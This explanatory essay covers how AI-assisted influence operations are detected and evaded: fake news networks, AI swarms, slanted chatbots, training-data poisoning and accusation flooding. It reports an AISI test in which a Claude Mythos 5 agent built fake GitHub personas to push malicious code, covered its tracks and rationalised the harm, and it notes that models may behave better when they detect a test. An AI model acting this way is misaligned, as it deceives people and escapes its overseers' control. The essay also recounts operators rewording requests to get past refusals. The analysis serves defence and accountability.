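Investigators often find a network by looking for accounts that are too similar to be independent. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) explains that older bot farms made this easier because they repeated themselves.

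Some AI-assisted networks still make this mistake. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 70 invented news websites that used the company's model Claude to write and rewrite articles. On September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic traced them to a French advertising agency.

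If five unconnected websites each covered the same story at a random moment in one day, the chance that all five would publish within three minutes of each other would be about 5 × (3 ÷ 1,440)⁴, or 1 in 10 billion. Such timing is a strong clue of coordination, but an investigator still has to rule out a shared source, because real newsrooms react to the same events and reprint the same agency reports.

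An operator could remove that clue by having AI word each article differently and spread the articles over the day. Two unconnected sites would publish within three minutes of each other by chance about once in 240 times, so an occasional match in timing would be weak evidence of a connection.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a more advanced version, the "malicious AI swarm". Its AI agents have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, and adapt to how people respond. They need little human oversight and can work across several platforms if needed. One persona might discuss football for months before it mentions an election. Its history would look ordinary, and its slang, interests and posting times would differ from those of the other personas.

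The personas must still promote something, or the operator gains nothing. Schroeder and colleagues suggest watching for groups of accounts whose views drift in the same direction. But the views of real people who join a movement also shift together, sometimes very quickly, and an operator could train a swarm to imitate that pattern.

### How operators use AI now

Fully autonomous swarms remain mostly a prediction. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that any swarm is running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams to come first, in which people supply local knowledge and judgement and AI supplies translation, variety and volume.

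Current practice fits that expectation. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used it to produce articles. She adds that it is still unclear whether such campaigns influence public opinion. Her examples come from Anthropic's report on nine operations.

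The largest set of fake accounts in that report had about 1,000 accounts on X, aimed mainly at Malaysia. Anthropic linked them to a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to the platform controlling them. The software made each account behave normally for a while before using it in a campaign, and regularly changed the account's internet address. Someone reading the posts would see none of this. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several social media platforms.

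AI companies can see a campaign while operators are still planning it, whereas social media platforms usually see it only after the posts appear. Both may see too little if the operator runs a model on its own computer and varies the accounts' behaviour. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which small models on ordinary hardware made it faster and cheaper to produce political posts for invented personas, though nobody has tested these models in a real coordinated campaign.

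Outsiders still help find these operations. Anthropic found one of the nine, which placed Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic, after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The project had already shown that the Russian mercenary group Wagner created and funded the station. The tip led Anthropic to the right account, and Anthropic could then see from its logs how the operator wrote scripts and scored the station's staff.

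### A slanted chatbot

Social media posts are public, so a suspicious reader can compare them and a researcher can search an archive for them later, as Linvill did with the posts about data centres. A chatbot's answer appears on one person's screen. If a company told its chatbot to favour a candidate slightly, each user would see a few answers without knowing what others received.

Users who compared their chatbots' answers would still have trouble spotting a slant, because chatbots word their answers differently each time and respond to how a question is phrased. A screenshot may be fake or leave out the question that produced the answer. People noticed Grok's replies about South Africa within hours partly because Grok posted them publicly on X. Few people in the experiments noticed a chatbot's hidden persuasion, so complaints alone probably won't expose a subtle slant.

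The repeated outside audits that Velez and colleagues suggest can supply the missing comparison. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests how chatbots respond to false claims. In late April 2026, it tested the free version of Claude on 20 false claims that Russian or pro-Iranian sources had spread. For each claim, it wrote one prompt as an innocent user, one as a user who assumed the claim was true, and one as a propagandist. NewsGuard could compare the results with its earlier audits, in which Claude had never cited Iranian state-affiliated media.

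A small slant takes many questions to detect. Suppose a hidden instruction raises the share of a chatbot's answers that favour one side from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 390 answers from before it and 390 from after. With 60 answers from each period, the auditor could reliably detect only a much larger change, to about 75%.

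Direct questions may miss a chatbot that promotes something only when the subject comes up naturally. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, the subject came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. An auditor who imitated those users would need about 11,500 conversations to collect 390 that mentioned it. That would be a huge job for a person, but another AI model could hold most of them.

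A company could still evade an audit by recognising the auditor's accounts, or by slanting answers only for certain people, such as undecided voters in one state. Auditors would then need conversations from a wide range of real users, who would have to agree to share them.

An audit that finds a slant doesn't show who caused it, either. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. The video was linked to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who saw only the tools' answers might have blamed the companies for attacking Talarico.

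Outsiders may also try to influence a chatbot through its training data. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues discuss the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect them. The records of the company that runs the chatbot are the best way to tell whether an answer came from a hidden instruction, from training or from a web page the chatbot had just read.

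### An agent that made fake accounts

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI let the agents use the open internet and switched off some of the models' safety filters, but nobody told the agents to deceive anyone.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, that tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent invented several people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. This was covert influence on a very small scale, aimed at one person.

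In *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, Constantin (2026) reports that the maintainer refused the proposed change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

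Suspicion worked well here because the people involved could inspect the code and would have lost little by wrongly rejecting it. AISI found no resulting harm but concluded that the agents came close to succeeding in several cases, and that human vigilance, not a reliable technical barrier, had stopped them.

AISI found the agent through its general security monitoring, not through the maintainer's refusal. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, the monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff then read the agent's records, found the proposed code change, and stopped all the test runs within an hour of the alert. They eventually identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and an OpenAI model for the other two.

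An outsider who saw the fake accounts might reasonably have blamed criminals or a foreign state. They would have recognized the deception but misidentified its source. AISI set the task and Anthropic trained the model, but neither asked for fake accounts. Investigators normally look for a sponsor with a motive, which this case didn't have.

Even someone monitoring an agent's logged reasoning could read a harmless explanation for harmful behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran the model in simulated versions of the test. It frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

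Anthropic treated the conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty (Arghire, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, 2026). Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models detected the test (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). If they detected it, their better behaviour is weaker evidence of what they would do elsewhere. AISI cautions that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions and can't say how likely they are outside tests.

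The agents left another public clue on GitHub, where one posted messages inviting other agents working on the same challenge to cooperate. Later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind. Someone who saw those messages could easily have taken them for a joke, especially after what happened on Moltbook.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and humans are only supposed to watch. It became famous in early 2026 for posts in which agents seemed to invent religions and write manifestos against humanity. Fortune (2026) reported that conversations in which agents plotted human extinction appear to have been largely fake.

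Other popular screenshots showed agents looking for ways to talk privately. A researcher investigated the three most viral ones and traced two to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, according to a separate article in Fortune (2026). The third showed a post that didn't exist. The apparent evidence of machines conspiring was therefore partly hidden advertising by humans. This differs from the usual false alarm, in which accusers mistake real people for bots.

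The public had no good way to separate the two. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Fortune (2026) that some posts were probably in between, written by AI after a person had suggested the subject. Outsiders got better evidence because the site had left its database open. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. Reporters also found that the flaw let people post as any agent.

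Most of the content may still have come from AI. GPTZero's *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts* found that AI had written most of the posts it sampled, but that the few human ones drew a disproportionate share of the attention. GPTZero sells AI-detection software, and its sample was small. If the same pattern holds across the site, people who judged Moltbook by its most popular posts were relying on an unrepresentative sample. But anyone who concluded from Moltbook that stories about agents working together are always hoaxes would have wrongly dismissed AISI's test six months later.

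### False accusations and decoys

An operator can use AI to make accusations as well as propaganda. The Malaysian network posed as a tool for fighting disinformation. Its operators used Claude to write false intelligence dossiers about an opposition politician and civil-society organisations, although Claude's research found nothing to support the allegations. When Claude refused a request, they negotiated milder wording. They also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. The contract could have made a company that ran fake accounts an official source of warnings about fake accounts.

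Fake accounts can also flood investigators with reports. In the earlier example, a team with time for 10,000 checks found about 60 covert accounts when it picked at random from 100,500 accusations. It found about 685 when it ranked accounts by how many of five independent people had accused them.

An operator could easily exploit a system that ranks accounts by their number of accusers. Suppose the operator has 1,000 personas, as many as the Malaysian network, and each reports 60 innocent accounts. That is enough to give 10,000 innocent accounts six accusers each. A team that chose accounts at random would now find about 37 covert ones (10,000 × 600 ÷ 160,500). A team that started with the most accused accounts would find none, because at most five real people had accused any covert account.

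Investigators could respond by giving less weight to accusers whose earlier reports proved wrong. The operator would also risk exposing its personas, since investigators could notice hundreds of accounts repeatedly reporting the same innocent people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues foresee this kind of attack on software that lets users label suspected swarms, where an operator could use the labels to blacklist its opponents and approve its own propaganda.

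They also suggest that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads confusion. An operator could run a crude campaign for investigators to find while a quieter one continued. They offer no documented example of an AI decoy, but people tried similar tricks before AI made them cheap. A Russian website boasted about its fake accounts in 2018, and a campaign in Alabama used accounts made to look Russian.

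### Cheaper checking

Investigators can use the same technology. CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars* used a Claude model and other software to sort Bluesky posts from suspected Iranian accounts by theme. AISI has searched the records of its own tests for earlier problems. It had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

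Automated checking could help a suspicious public much more than greater vigilance would. Suppose an AI system examines all 100,500 of the cautious public's accusations, confirms 80% of the covert accounts and wrongly confirms 5% of the innocent ones. It would pass on 480 covert accounts and about 5,000 innocent ones. A team with time for 10,000 checks could examine them all and find 480 covert accounts, instead of the 60 it would find without the AI screening.

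The gain is much smaller if the AI system flags the same innocent accounts as the public does. If it wrongly confirmed 40% of them, it would pass on about 40,000, and the team would find about 119 covert accounts. These rates are invented, but they show why a checker needs evidence that the accusers didn't have. The CSIS researchers began with accounts that people already suspected, so their model could describe what those accounts posted but not establish who ran them.

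Members of the public also use AI to check for influence campaigns. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) describes how people reacted to the Pentagon's more recent campaigns, which use advertisements to reach millions. Some added Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X, and others asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, about the ads. Asking a chatbot takes seconds, but it gives the company behind the chatbot influence over which campaigns people recognise. xAI has changed Grok's instructions, so users have reason to compare its answers with another source.

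### Finding an audience

AI can create personas much more easily than it can attract an audience for them. The 70 news websites that Anthropic traced to the French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic examined drew little visible response. Across the nine operations, the widest genuine reach came from state media that already had an audience. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic, for instance, broadcast its material every day on FM radio.

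Operators can also spread stories through influencers who already have an audience. Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren told Jackson and Hendrix about 11 false stories that a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 spread about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, mostly in this way. The stories were about luxury purchases, and each contained a word, such as "Cartier", that people had hardly ever used in posts about him, so the researchers could count how often that word appeared alongside his name before and after the story came out. In the week after its release, a story accounted for an average of 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy on X.

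That is a large share, although a word count can't show whether people believed the story. It also shows a weakness of large campaigns. When they get people talking, they leave a public record that researchers can measure without the platform's private data. But Linvill and Warren already knew which stories were false and which words to count. A swarm that argued for a common opinion in ordinary language would leave no distinctive words to count.

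A slanted chatbot already has an audience, so the need to find one gives the public much less protection. The covert effects in the experiments were small, but a company could slant its chatbot's answers to all of its users for years. An agent like the one in AISI's test needs to persuade only one person.

### When the AI company is the suspect

An AI company can't be the only one to check whether its chatbot is slanted or its agents have deceived people. In both cases, someone outside the company needs to be able to compare its public behaviour with its private records.

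Independent researchers have done something similar for social media. DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations from 2019 to 2024. The platforms decided what to remove, and the researchers examined what the accounts had done and whether anyone had paid attention. Their work gave the public a second opinion on the networks that platforms chose to share, but it couldn't reveal networks that platforms kept to themselves.

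AI companies have begun to allow closer inspection. After Claude models mistakenly gained access to the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it. METR has far more access than a suspicious user could get, but it needed Anthropic's consent, and a company with something to hide could refuse.

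Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose a permanent network of universities, non-profits and international institutions that would combine technical evidence with journalism, public reports and whistleblowers. The network could compare complaints about a chatbot with the results of repeated audits, and ask for the company's records when the two agree. It would need a legal right to those records in cases where the company had the most reason to withhold them.
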